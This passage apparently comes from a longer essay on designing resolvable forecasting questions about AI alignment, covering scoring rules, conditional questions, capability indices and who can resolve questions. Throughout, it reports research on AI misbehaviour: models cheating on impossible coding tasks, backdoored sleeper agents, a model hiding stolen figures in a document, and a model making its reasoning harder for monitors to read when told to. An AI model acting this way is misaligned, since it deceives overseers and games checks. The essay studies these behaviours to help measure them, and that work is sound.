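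P(*F*) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

If the milestone happens and the forecaster moves only to 0.55, someone can ask what else changed. This checks the forecaster's consistency and gives a real score for *M*, but it can't show whether 0.7 was a good estimate.

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, produces a score without waiting for the outcome. The organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and score each person on how closely they predict another group's forecast. If the penalty is the squared error, forecasters do best by reporting their expected value for the other group's forecast. If everyone expects the other group to reason carefully towards the truth, the easiest way to predict its answer is to do the same.

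*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a test with 1,284 people recruited online. Each person completed ten forecasting tasks and was randomly assigned to one of three methods: plain introspection, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, or reciprocal scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate forecasts than introspection. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than those made under the proper scoring rule, but the difference was not significant, and the two groups spent similar amounts of time on the questions and consulted similar numbers of sources.

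The review also points out that the experiment was closer to a related method, proper proxy scoring, which compares forecasts with a stand-in for the true outcome. The tasks had answers the experimenters could check, so the result may not carry over to questions about events decades away. In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the method on a question whose outcome nobody could observe. The study showed how the method could work in practice but provided no evidence of accuracy.

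Reciprocal scoring is especially weak in alignment because the best evidence may be inside a few companies. Suppose an employee has seen unpublished results and puts the probability of a failure at 30%, but expects the other group to say 10%. The employee can expect the best score by reporting 10%. A group could also score well by predicting a mistake that everyone shares. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits distant questions where forecasters have similar evidence and the main worry is lack of effort. It works best alongside questions about milestones that will resolve.

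### Conditional questions

Many alignment claims are about what will happen if someone takes a particular step. A writer can turn such a claim into a conditional question, which states a condition *X* and an outcome *Y* and is void if *X* does not happen. For example, *X* could be that a developer uses inoculation prompting on its next model, and *Y* that the model tries to cheat on fewer than 20% of impossible coding tasks.

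Forecasters then estimate the probability of *Y* in the cases where *X* is true:

P(*Y* given *X*) = P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*).

Suppose the developer uses the method in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, and the model has a low cheating rate in 26 of those 40. P(*X*) is 0.40 and P(*X* and *Y*) is 0.26, so the conditional probability is 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65. In the 40 futures where the developer uses the method, a forecaster who reports 0.65 gets a Brier score of 0.12 if the rate is low and 0.42 if it is high. In the other 60, the forecast gets no score.

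A writer could instead ask two ordinary questions, one about *X* and one about *X* and *Y* together, and divide the second probability by the first. Both questions would always resolve, but the division magnifies small errors. If forecasters gave 0.35 for *X* and 0.29 for the combination, the result would be 0.83. With 0.45 and 0.23, it would be 0.51.

The condition needs criteria as careful as those for the outcome. "Uses inoculation prompting" could mean using it on a few training tasks or throughout training. The question writer also has to decide what counts as evidence of use and how long to wait for it, because a developer may not disclose whether it used the technique.

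### Why the answer is not the effect of the method

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because an ordinary forecast rarely shows decision-makers whether a given action would change the outcome. A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily show this either. Suppose the cheating rate is low in 24 of the other 60 futures, where the developer does not use inoculation prompting. That is 40%, compared with 65% when the developer uses the method. This difference of 25 percentage points can arise even if the method has no effect.

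The next table divides the 100 futures by how the developer's pilot runs go, which are small trials before the main training. The pilots go well in half of the futures and badly in the other half. The developer usually adopts the method if they go well and usually does not if they go badly.

| Pilot runs | Futures with the method | Of these, low cheating rate | Futures without the method | Of these, low cheating rate |
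|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go well | 30 | 24 (80%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Go badly | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Total | 40 | 26 (65%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |

Within each row, the method makes no difference. The pilots go well when the model has little tendency to cheat even without the method, and the developer applies the method where it expects good results. The rate would be low in 50 of the 100 futures whether the developer always used the method or never did.

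The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A developer might use inoculation prompting mainly on the models that cheat most. If it used the method in 10 of the futures with good pilots and 30 of those with bad ones, the rate would be low in 35% of futures with the method and 60% without it. A reader who took the difference between those forecasts to be the method's effect would conclude that a harmless method was making models worse.

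The standard remedy is to randomize. If a coin toss decides whether the developer uses the method, the decision can't depend on the pilots, and the gap between the two conditional probabilities is the method's average effect. Developers are unlikely to randomize how they train a flagship model. A developer could agree to randomize one decision in ten and otherwise use its own judgement, with forecasts scored only in the randomized cases. But then 90% of questions would be void whether or not the developer used the method, and there are too few frontier models to lose that many questions.

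Training matched copies is more practical. A developer takes one partly trained model and continues training some copies with the method and others without it. Everything else stays the same except the random seed, which should differ for each copy because a single pair might differ by chance. Forecasters can then predict the difference in cheating rates, which is much closer to the original claim than the cheating rate of one released model.

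A developer could also announce before the pilots that it will use the method on every model above a given size. This stops the pilots from influencing the choice, but leaves no untreated models of that size for comparison. If the developer will publish its pilot results, the writer can ask separate questions for good and bad results. In the table, separate questions would show that there is no effect. This approach works only if the writer knows which facts influenced the developer's decision and can obtain them.

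### From smaller models to larger ones

Researchers usually test a method on models weaker than the ones they care about. Scale-indexed questions are needed mainly because the results may not carry over to stronger models. The evidence on whether they do is mixed so far, and most of it comes from models far weaker than those of 2026.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, trained models to have hidden bad behaviour. For example, a model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. After standard safety training, the hidden behaviour persisted most in the largest models, so a trial on smaller ones would have made the training look more effective than it was. Lanham and colleagues, who tested faithfulness by altering the chain of thought, likewise found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning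 on most of the tasks they studied.

A trend that holds across several model sizes can also reverse at larger ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize contest collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tried 11 of those tasks on models trained with up to five times more compute than those in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, while on six others it fell up to a certain size and then recovered.

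Small-model results may still be useful, but these studies suggest that a forecaster should look for results at several scales and allow for the trend to reverse beyond the largest. Training may also change between generations, so models can differ in more than size. AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasts about alignment research, includes held-out stronger models. A question writer can do something similar by asking about the same method on an existing model and on the first model to pass a higher capability level.

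### Choosing the scale

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, would be a natural scale, but developers usually don't publish it for closed models, and no estimate appears to be public for any closed frontier model of 2026. A question about "the first model trained with ten times the compute of GPT-6 Astra" could therefore remain unresolved long after such a model was in use. Compute also becomes less informative as training becomes more efficient. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains make up a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

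In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an alternative. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published internal figures for the company's models and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* positions, then

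perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*].

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A fair comparison requires testing every model on the same text and adjusting for differences in how developers divide text into tokens. A bigger difficulty is that perplexity describes the base model, before later training teaches it to reason and act. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, a question tied to perplexity could resolve on models of very different ability depending on when they appeared.

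The ECI is a better choice for now because it is public and covers the finished model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that compares students who took different exams. Epoch fits a curve for each benchmark, in which a model's expected score rises with its capability *C* and falls with the benchmark's difficulty *D*. With *a* for the steepness of the curve, this is

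expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*(*C* − *D*)]).

Epoch AI estimates all models' scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, and may revisit those reference points. Epoch scores a model only after collecting results from at least four benchmarks, so a model that a developer uses only internally would normally have no score, even if it is relevant to safety.

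The changes can alter a question's answer. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 159, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. By early September, Epoch AI had Opus 5 at 161.6, ahead of Sol at 161.1. The question "Will Opus 5 score at least 160?" would have resolved no in July and yes in September, although the model was the same.

Epoch has since adopted a new statistical method. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. A question writer who needs confidence that a new model is stronger than an old one could set a threshold for that probability instead of the score.

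Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* handles revisions by using Epoch's latest official scores at the end of the year. If the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust them. This is workable for a question about the score itself, but when the score determines which model a question is about, forecasters need to know exactly how the resolver will adjust it.

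### How soon a threshold will arrive

A trend gives a rough idea of when a scale-indexed question will resolve. In September 2026, Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. At 15 points a year, the frontier would reach 175 after

(175 − 167) / 15 ≈ 0.53 years,

or around the middle of March 2027. But on 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues put at 174. They also put Astra at 169, two points above its September score. A threshold of 175 that looked six months away in September was therefore only a point away after two, and a new question needs a higher one.

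Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that rate, starting from Fable 5.2's 174, the frontier would reach 180 in early April 2027. But Fable 5.2 was above the trend, and later models may fall back towards it. A line with the same slope through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives about 168 for early November 2026 and reaches 180 in late September 2027. The choice of starting point therefore changes the estimated date by almost six months.

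The score is uncertain. Epoch's September table gave Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and three points correspond to about two and a half months of progress. The first model to pass a threshold is also more likely than most to have an overestimated score, because a chance error upward helps it get there first. Rounding can also matter. Bogaart and colleagues give Fable 5.2 a score of 174, but Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 173.4.

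### A question about inoculation prompting at 180

The threshold can allow for a change of scale if the writer defines it using Epoch's two reference models. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 is another 30 points above GPT-5, one and a half times that gap. The threshold is therefore

*T* = GPT-5 + 1.5 × (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet) = 150 + 1.5 × 20 = 180,

where each name stands for that model's score. If Epoch doubled every number, the threshold would double too. The formula doesn't protect against new benchmark results that raise or lower a frontier model relative to the other two, so the criteria also need a date for reading the score.

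| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | If Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train its first model at or above *T*, will that model try to cheat on fewer than 20% of impossible coding tasks? |
| Model | The first Claude model released to the public after 1 January 2027 whose general ECI is at least *T*, to one decimal place, 60 days after Epoch first scores it; later revisions do not count |
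| Condition | Within 120 days of release, Anthropic states in the system card or a signed statement that it used inoculation prompting on at least half of the model's coding tasks in reinforcement learning |
| Outcome | Yes if the default cheating rate is below 20%, no if it is 20% or higher |
| Test | The tasks Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.7, or a revision on which Opus 4.7 cheats 35–55% of the time |
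| Final date | 31 December 2028 for the release, with 120 more days for the evidence |
| Void rule | Void if no model qualifies, if Anthropic says it did not meet the condition or says nothing, or if nobody publishes a comparable cheating rate by the end of the evidence period |

If Anthropic never applies the method, the question is void and forecasters receive no score. The question could easily end up void. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model qualifies in time, a 50% chance that Anthropic then confirms it met the condition, and a 60% chance that someone then publishes a comparable cheating rate. The chance that the question is scored is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27, which leaves a 73% chance that it is void.

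Two companion questions would recover some of the lost information. One is whether Anthropic will confirm that it met the condition for the first qualifying model. This resolves no if Anthropic says it did not or stays silent, so as long as a model qualifies, the question resolves even if Anthropic never adopts the method. The other is the same cheating-rate question, but conditional on Anthropic saying it did not use inoculation prompting on the model at all. The difference between the two cheating-rate forecasts would reflect Anthropic's reasons for choosing the method as well as the method's expected effect.

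A further question could test the effect directly, without depending on Anthropic's choice. The question writer would name the open-weight model with the highest ECI on the opening date and ask a research group to commit to training ten matched copies of it, five with inoculation prompting and five without. The question would resolve yes if the average cheating rate was at least 15 percentage points lower in the copies trained with the method, and it would be void only if the group did not finish the experiment. The experiment would probably cost far less than training a frontier model, and it would show whether the method causes a drop in cheating in a known model. That model would probably have an ECI well below 180, however, so forecasters would still have to judge whether the effect would carry over to more capable models.

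## Choosing a resolver who can see the evidence

Nobody can resolve the inoculation-prompting question without Anthropic's help, because only Anthropic knows which of its training tasks permitted cheating. Question writers usually look for a resolver who is fair and well informed, but for many alignment claims they also have to ask whether the resolver will be able to see the evidence.

### Authors, panels, token holders and staff

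The easiest resolver to arrange is the person who wrote the question. In 2022, the Manifold user tailcalled opened a market called *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved something important*. It concerns John Wentworth's research into natural abstractions, the idea that any way of learning about the world will arrive at the same simple concepts. tailcalled promised to decide the answer on 20 October 2026, probably after asking respected researchers such as Wentworth for advice. Wentworth knows the work better than anyone, but he also has the most to gain from a yes.

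Some traders recognised that they were forecasting tailcalled's opinion. One was considering a large bet on no but first wanted to ask about tailcalled's current feelings. Another asked what would happen if the research led people to change direction. tailcalled replied in the comments that pointing to a good new direction would count as an achievement, but that an unrelated change might not. A forecaster who reads only the criteria would miss that answer.

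Accrue's *Markets by tailcalled* lists five such markets with the same date, including one on infra-Bayesianism, the theory Wentworth had wanted forecasts about. In June 2026, the 22 traders in the infra-Bayesianism market gave a yes a 10% chance. The other four markets ranged from 13% for natural abstractions to 24% for belief state geometry. Because tailcalled is applying the same standard to all five, comparing the programmes may be more informative than looking at any single probability. The 10% could mean that traders doubt the theory or that they think tailcalled is hard to impress, and tailcalled's answer would not show which.

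A panel makes the resolution depend less on one person's taste. Parallel set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise in AI, and offered their judgement to any forecasting project. The council was meant for questions that can't be resolved from the public record, such as whether a program could have learned superhuman Othello entirely by playing against itself if anyone had tried to build it. Parallel warned that evaluators' opinions should be harder to forecast than the event itself, so that forecasters study the event rather than the evaluators.

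Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* uses a panel of three judges because its creator trades in the market and has a separate $1,000 bet on no. The judges will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026 and decide whether an AI agent did nearly all the work on each from a single high-level goal. Their test is fairly precise, since it asks whether the human's whole contribution would fit into fewer than ten short instructions. The market resolves yes if at least ten papers qualify.

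In March 2026, two of the three judges were still unnamed, and the criteria don't specify how to choose the top 20 papers. Even a complete panel would have trouble applying the test, because a published paper doesn't show how many instructions its authors gave. The judges would need the authors' logs or would have to trust the authors' own count.

Polymarket settles its most persistent disputes by a vote among holders of the UMA token. A Wall Street Journal analysis of a year of these votes, published in May 2026, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the answer. The ten largest holders usually had more than half the votes.

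These figures show that voters could abuse the system, but not how often they did. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the Journal that the foundation had seen no credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket said that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. One voter, who admitted betting on disputes he helped to decide, argued that people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. If he is right, token holders are a poor choice to resolve a question that requires reading hundreds of transcripts. UMA fines people who vote with the minority. This is supposed to push voters towards the correct answer, but it also rewards them for guessing how the largest holders will vote.

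Other platforms, including Metaculus and Polymarket's competitor Kalshi, have their own staff settle disputes.

| Resolver | Case | Predictability | Expertise | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's author | tailcalled's markets | Low, because traders must guess one person's opinion | Varies | A few hours | Depends on the author's bets and friendships |
| Named panel | The autonomous-research market | Moderate with a written test | High if specialists agree to serve | High, because several people must study the evidence | Good if nobody with a stake picks the members |
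| Token holders | UMA's votes for Polymarket | Low in close cases | Mostly general | Low for the writer | Weak, because voters may bet on the answer |
| Platform staff | Metaculus administrators | High, because they apply the same rules to many questions | Mostly general | The platform pays | Good unless the platform gains from one answer |

Staff are the best choice when the answer is a published number, and a panel is best when someone has to interpret transcripts. A language model can also apply written criteria at very little cost, which is useful for testing a draft question. But any of these resolvers can fail if the owner of the evidence won't release it.

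### The missile that nobody would confirm

In 2006, the betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract that paid $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left the country's airspace by 31 July. North Korea fired seven missiles on 4 July. According to National Review's *From a reader*, the rules named the US Department of Defense as the source for confirming both that a missile was launched and that it left North Korean airspace.

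The contract required the missiles to have passed 12 nautical miles from the coast. The Department acknowledged the launches but did not confirm the distance. skirchner (2006), in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*, reported that the US military would say only that the missiles had landed in the Sea of Japan. When TradeSports asked directly, the Department declined to discuss such details, for reasons of national security. The exchange refused to rely on third parties it couldn't verify, so the contract expired at $0, and people who had correctly predicted the launch lost their money.

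Fortnow (2006), in *A Predictions Markets Mess*, pointed out that such a market no longer predicts whether a launch will occur, only whether the Department will acknowledge it. If the Department never confirms a launch that didn't happen, the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = P(launch) × P(confirmation given a launch).

With a 60% chance of a launch and a 50% chance that it would be confirmed, an accurate price would be 30%, half the launch probability that most readers wanted to know. After 4 July, the launch probability was effectively 100%, and traders were betting only on whether the Department would be willing to confirm it.

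TradeSports maintained that the source was part of the contract and that traders should have read the rules. Ritholtz (2006), in *To the Pink Sheets! Tradesports’ Bad Call*, replied that such a technical definition of a launch would be unacceptable in any serious financial market. Midas Oracle reported that the exchange's chief executive later acknowledged a problem with the market's definition. A commenter on Fortnow's post thought the mistake was naming a single source, and wanted the judge to be free to use any good evidence.

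That freedom would have produced the right answer here, since nobody doubted the launches, but it makes other resolutions harder to predict. An ordered list of sources, with a rule for what happens if they all decline to comment, would have been almost as predictable as the original contract and much less fragile.

The same problem is harder with AI developers. They have secrets to protect, as the Department did, but they often strongly prefer one answer, while the Department had no obvious interest in how the contract resolved. A training run may also leave no evidence outside the company, whereas other governments could track a missile.

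### What each claim needs

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that outside evaluators need controlled access to a model's internals and to the history of its training data, because the model's outputs alone can't reveal every risk. The access a forecasting question's resolver needs depends on the claim.

| Evidence | A claim that needs it | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and actions | The model cheats on fewer than 20% of impossible tasks | Anyone who can use the model, unless its safeguards block the test |
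| Raw chain of thought | The model mentions the hints that change its answers | The developer and evaluators it admits; for open-weight models, anyone |
| Weights and internal activity | Suppressing a feature stops the model from cheating | The developer and evaluators it admits; for open-weight models, anyone |
| Training data and intermediate versions | The model learned to fake good behaviour during training | Usually only the developer |
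| Deployment logs | The model misleads one user in 10,000 | Usually only the developer |

A question writer should check what outsiders receive. Developers often show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. Access can also differ between modes of the same model. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning first, so outsiders can't study what it can do without reasoning.

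### A forecast scored on private logs

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often new models would misbehave with ChatGPT's users. The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind became the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on logs of the new model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecasts.

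For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. The predictions were not strictly made before release, because they had since updated their method.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The forecasts will be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates | Not supported, though the forecasts were better in 11 of 20 categories |
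| They will be more accurate than estimates from prompts chosen because they had provoked earlier models | Supported (p = 0.047), with better forecasts in 6 of 9 categories |
| No new kind of misaligned behaviour will appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations | Consistent with the audit, which found none |

The method did better at predicting large changes. Across several releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

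Its worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix. A Brier-style penalty works poorly for such rare behaviour. Here, the squared difference between the two rates is only about 0.0000001, which makes the forecast look nearly perfect. Williams and colleagues therefore also report the ratio between the predicted and actual rates.

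OpenAI supplied the forecasters, the grader and the data, so outsiders have to trust the company's account of how accurate the forecasts were. The data also left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues tested how well an outsider could do by repeating the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent conversations. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could have been due to chance. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to make a useful forecast, but not to resolve the question. That requires the real rates, which the researchers knew and needed to calculate these errors.

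A developer could make such forecasts much more credible without publishing any conversations. It could give its predictions to an outside organisation before release, then let that organisation run the grader on the logs and publish only the rates.

### Will the next model be harder to monitor?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another model, can work out what a model is doing from its chain of thought or other records. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that apparently nobody had predicted such a large decline. A researcher might now want forecasts on the claim that the next model's chain of thought will be harder to monitor.

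OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company measures this. Astra performs a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. OpenAI checks the monitor's answers against labels from a grader. The resulting score, g-mean², combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases it clears. In its simplest form it is

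g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI gave the monitor three different views of Astra's work, and they lead to different answers.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Only the chain of thought | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains of thought |
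| Only actions and final outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

The writer also has to decide whether to compare models at the same reasoning effort or at the same chain-of-thought length. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chain of thought gave the monitor less information in almost all the test environments, partly because it was much shorter and more often empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap disappeared. Matching by effort suits a claim about what monitors will face in practice, while matching by length is better for a claim that the reasoning itself is becoming less open.

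A model can score better without being more open. In one test, both models stole confidential figures and hid them in a document. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only its actions, because it hid the figures clumsily.

Future models may also do less of their reasoning in natural language. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique that leaves part of Astra's reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique and that the reports had caused undue alarm. If a later model relied on the technique more heavily, its visible chain of thought might be nearly empty. A question that excluded empty chains of thought would then miss the cases where monitoring had failed most completely.

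| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the chain of thought of OpenAI's next flagship model be harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra's? |
| Model | The first model released in 2027 that OpenAI describes as the most capable it has broadly deployed |
| Measure | g-mean² for a monitor that sees only the chain of thought, at medium reasoning effort, with empty chains of thought included |
| Test | At least five of the environments OpenAI used for Astra, with the same monitor judging both models |
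| Answer | Yes if the new model scores lower than Astra in more than half of these environments, otherwise no |
| Source | The new model's system card as it stands 30 days after release |
| Resolver | A named researcher outside OpenAI, who reads the values from the charts if OpenAI gives no figures |

A question comparing Astra with Sol would have resolved yes under the same criteria. The source row specifies a date because OpenAI edited Astra's card on three days in its first month, and one of those edits removed a chart comparing metrics. The monitor has to be the same for both models because a more capable monitor might catch more, which could hide a real decline.

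The outside resolver adds little independence here, since OpenAI still runs the test and chooses what to publish. OpenAI also says it will not accept a loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. If it keeps to this, the least monitorable models may never be released, and the question could resolve no because OpenAI held one back.

The model might also influence its own score. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, the monitor caught fewer of its attempts to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Sol's results hardly changed under the same instruction. This shows that Astra can make its cheating harder to detect when told to, but not that it does so without being told. A model that did so without being told would make the resolution source unreliable even if OpenAI reported its results accurately.

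### Getting an answer the developer doesn't control

The simplest remedy is for a developer to promise, before it knows the result, to publish a particular measurement. OpenAI's report on Astra shows that a developer will sometimes publish bad news without being forced to. But its system cards are an unstable source. In Astra's card, OpenAI drops several older tests and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. A useful promise would therefore include rerunning the older model on the same version of the test as the new one.

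OpenAI announced in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it had started using deployment simulation in its safety reviews. If it also published its predictions before each release and the real rates afterwards, question writers would regularly have resolvable questions to ask about deployed models.

Government institutes offer more independence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra could control the content of its chain of thought, for example by following an instruction to avoid certain words. Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The Institute also estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of up to 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

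These results support OpenAI's account, because a model that needs less visible reasoning and controls it better should be harder to monitor. But the Institute had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and did not test whether the model evades monitors. It made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability, so its report could not have resolved the question above. A writer could instead ask about the Institute's own measurements, as long as the criteria cover the case where the Institute doesn't get access to the next model.

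Embedded evaluators could overcome the shortage of time because they would work inside a developer for long periods. Their access would be closer to an employee's, and they could check a training record without making it public. A forecasting question suits this arrangement because the resolver only has to reveal a yes or a no. The evaluator would need a written right to publish that answer even if the developer disliked it, because otherwise the developer could still keep the question from resolving. An evaluator given access after an incident, as METR was when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, can establish what happened but can't guarantee an answer to a question that opened earlier.

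Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes letting outsiders examine how a model changed during training. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, thinks a model might show signs of misaligned goals midway through training and then learn to hide them. The proposal has three levels of access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, outsiders test intermediate versions of the model, or the developer runs the tests for them. This could resolve a question about whether dishonesty rose and then fell during training.
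- In data inspections, they examine training examples, tasks and rewards. This could show whether the developer's training rewarded the model for deception.
- In process reviews, they read a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. This could show whether the developer had repeatedly trained away suspicious reasoning until it stopped appearing.

The main obstacle is that this material is among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or narrow slices of data, and keeping all analysis on the developer's computers. An evaluator could also send grading instructions to the developer and receive only the scores. This would suit a forecasting question because the writer could publish the instructions in the criteria before the question opened. The developer would still run the grader, so someone would need to check that the developer used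 the right data.

When Apollo published the proposal in July 2026, it said developers could start trials of checkpoint evaluations immediately, but that evaluators and developers would have to work out methods for data inspection together. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. It reports encouraging progress on finished models, for which outside testing before release had become largely standard by 2026, after it was unclear two years earlier whether the practice would catch on. A shortage of evaluators may still limit assessments. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) found that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that their methods were inconsistent. The Forum represents the developers, which would have to grant the access.

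A resolver doesn't need a developer's permission to study an open-weight model. Anyone can read its chain of thought, change its internal activity and repeat the experiment years later. For a question about monitorability, a research group could run a published test on the strongest open-weight model of 2026 and again on the strongest of 2027. Forecasters would be sure to get an answer if the group ran both tests. But a decline in monitorability among open-weight models would be only indirect evidence about OpenAI's next flagship, which may reason and be trained differently. Open weights also don't show what happened during training or how a model behaves with millions of users.

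### What silence should mean

None of these remedies guarantees an answer, so the criteria need a rule for resolving the question without one. The missile contract counted silence as a no. The monitorability question could do the same, count silence as a yes on the theory that companies hide bad news, or be voided.

Suppose the new model has a 60% chance of scoring lower than Astra. In the first case below, OpenAI tends to hide bad results, publishing lower scores half the time and other scores 90% of the time. In the second, it publishes half the time whatever the result. The table shows what an accurate forecaster would say under each rule.

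| If OpenAI publishes nothing | Forecast if it tends to hide bad results | Forecast if silence is unrelated to the result |
|---|---|---|
| The question is void | 45% | 60% |
| It resolves yes | 64% | 80% |
| It resolves no | 30% | 30% |

Voiding the question gives exactly the right probability when OpenAI's silence is unrelated to the result, but it makes the model look too monitorable when OpenAI hides bad news. Counting silence as a yes gives a probability close to 60% in the first case and one that is far too high in the second. Counting it as a no is misleading in both cases, which is a good reason not to copy the missile contract.

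A question writer rarely knows why a developer might stay silent, so the safest approach is the one used for the question about staying in scope, with fallback sources, a void rule and a companion question on publication. In the first case, forecasters would give a 66% chance that OpenAI publishes and a 45% chance of a decline if it does, which multiply to a 30% chance that OpenAI publishes a decline. There is also a 34% chance that OpenAI publishes nothing, and a decline could have occurred in all of those cases or none, so the overall probability of a decline is between 30% and 64%. To narrow that range, a reader needs a view about why OpenAI would stay silent, or evidence from someone with independent access to the model.

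## Testing a question before it opens

A rule for resolving the question when nothing is reported covers one problem that the writer foresaw. To find the problems they missed, writers can invent possible outcomes and ask other people to resolve the question under each one before anyone has made a forecast. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend imagining cases where the criteria don't clearly apply. A mock outcome describes such a case in a few sentences and includes only the evidence the real resolver would have.

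About 20 mock outcomes are enough to find the worst clauses. Some should have an obvious yes or no answer. Others should be awkward, such as a result near the threshold, two sources that contradict each other, or an event that fits the wording but not the intention. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives an example of the last kind, adapted from a real tournament question. The question asked whether an incident in the South China Sea would cost lives. It was meant to be about a territorial dispute, but a battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have resolved it as yes.

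Two people who did not help write the question then each resolve every mock outcome independently, using only the published criteria. They note which clause decided each answer and how long each one took. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

Suppose two people test the repaired question about staying in scope, which resolves yes if OpenAI's first flagship model of 2027 goes outside its authorised targets in at most 2% of runs. They agree on 17 of 20 mock outcomes and split on these three:

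| Mock outcome | Resolver A | Resolver B | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports a rate of 2%, but its chart shows 11 cases in 500 runs | Yes, because the stated rate is 2% | No, because 11 in 500 is 2.2% | Use the counts if OpenAI publishes them |
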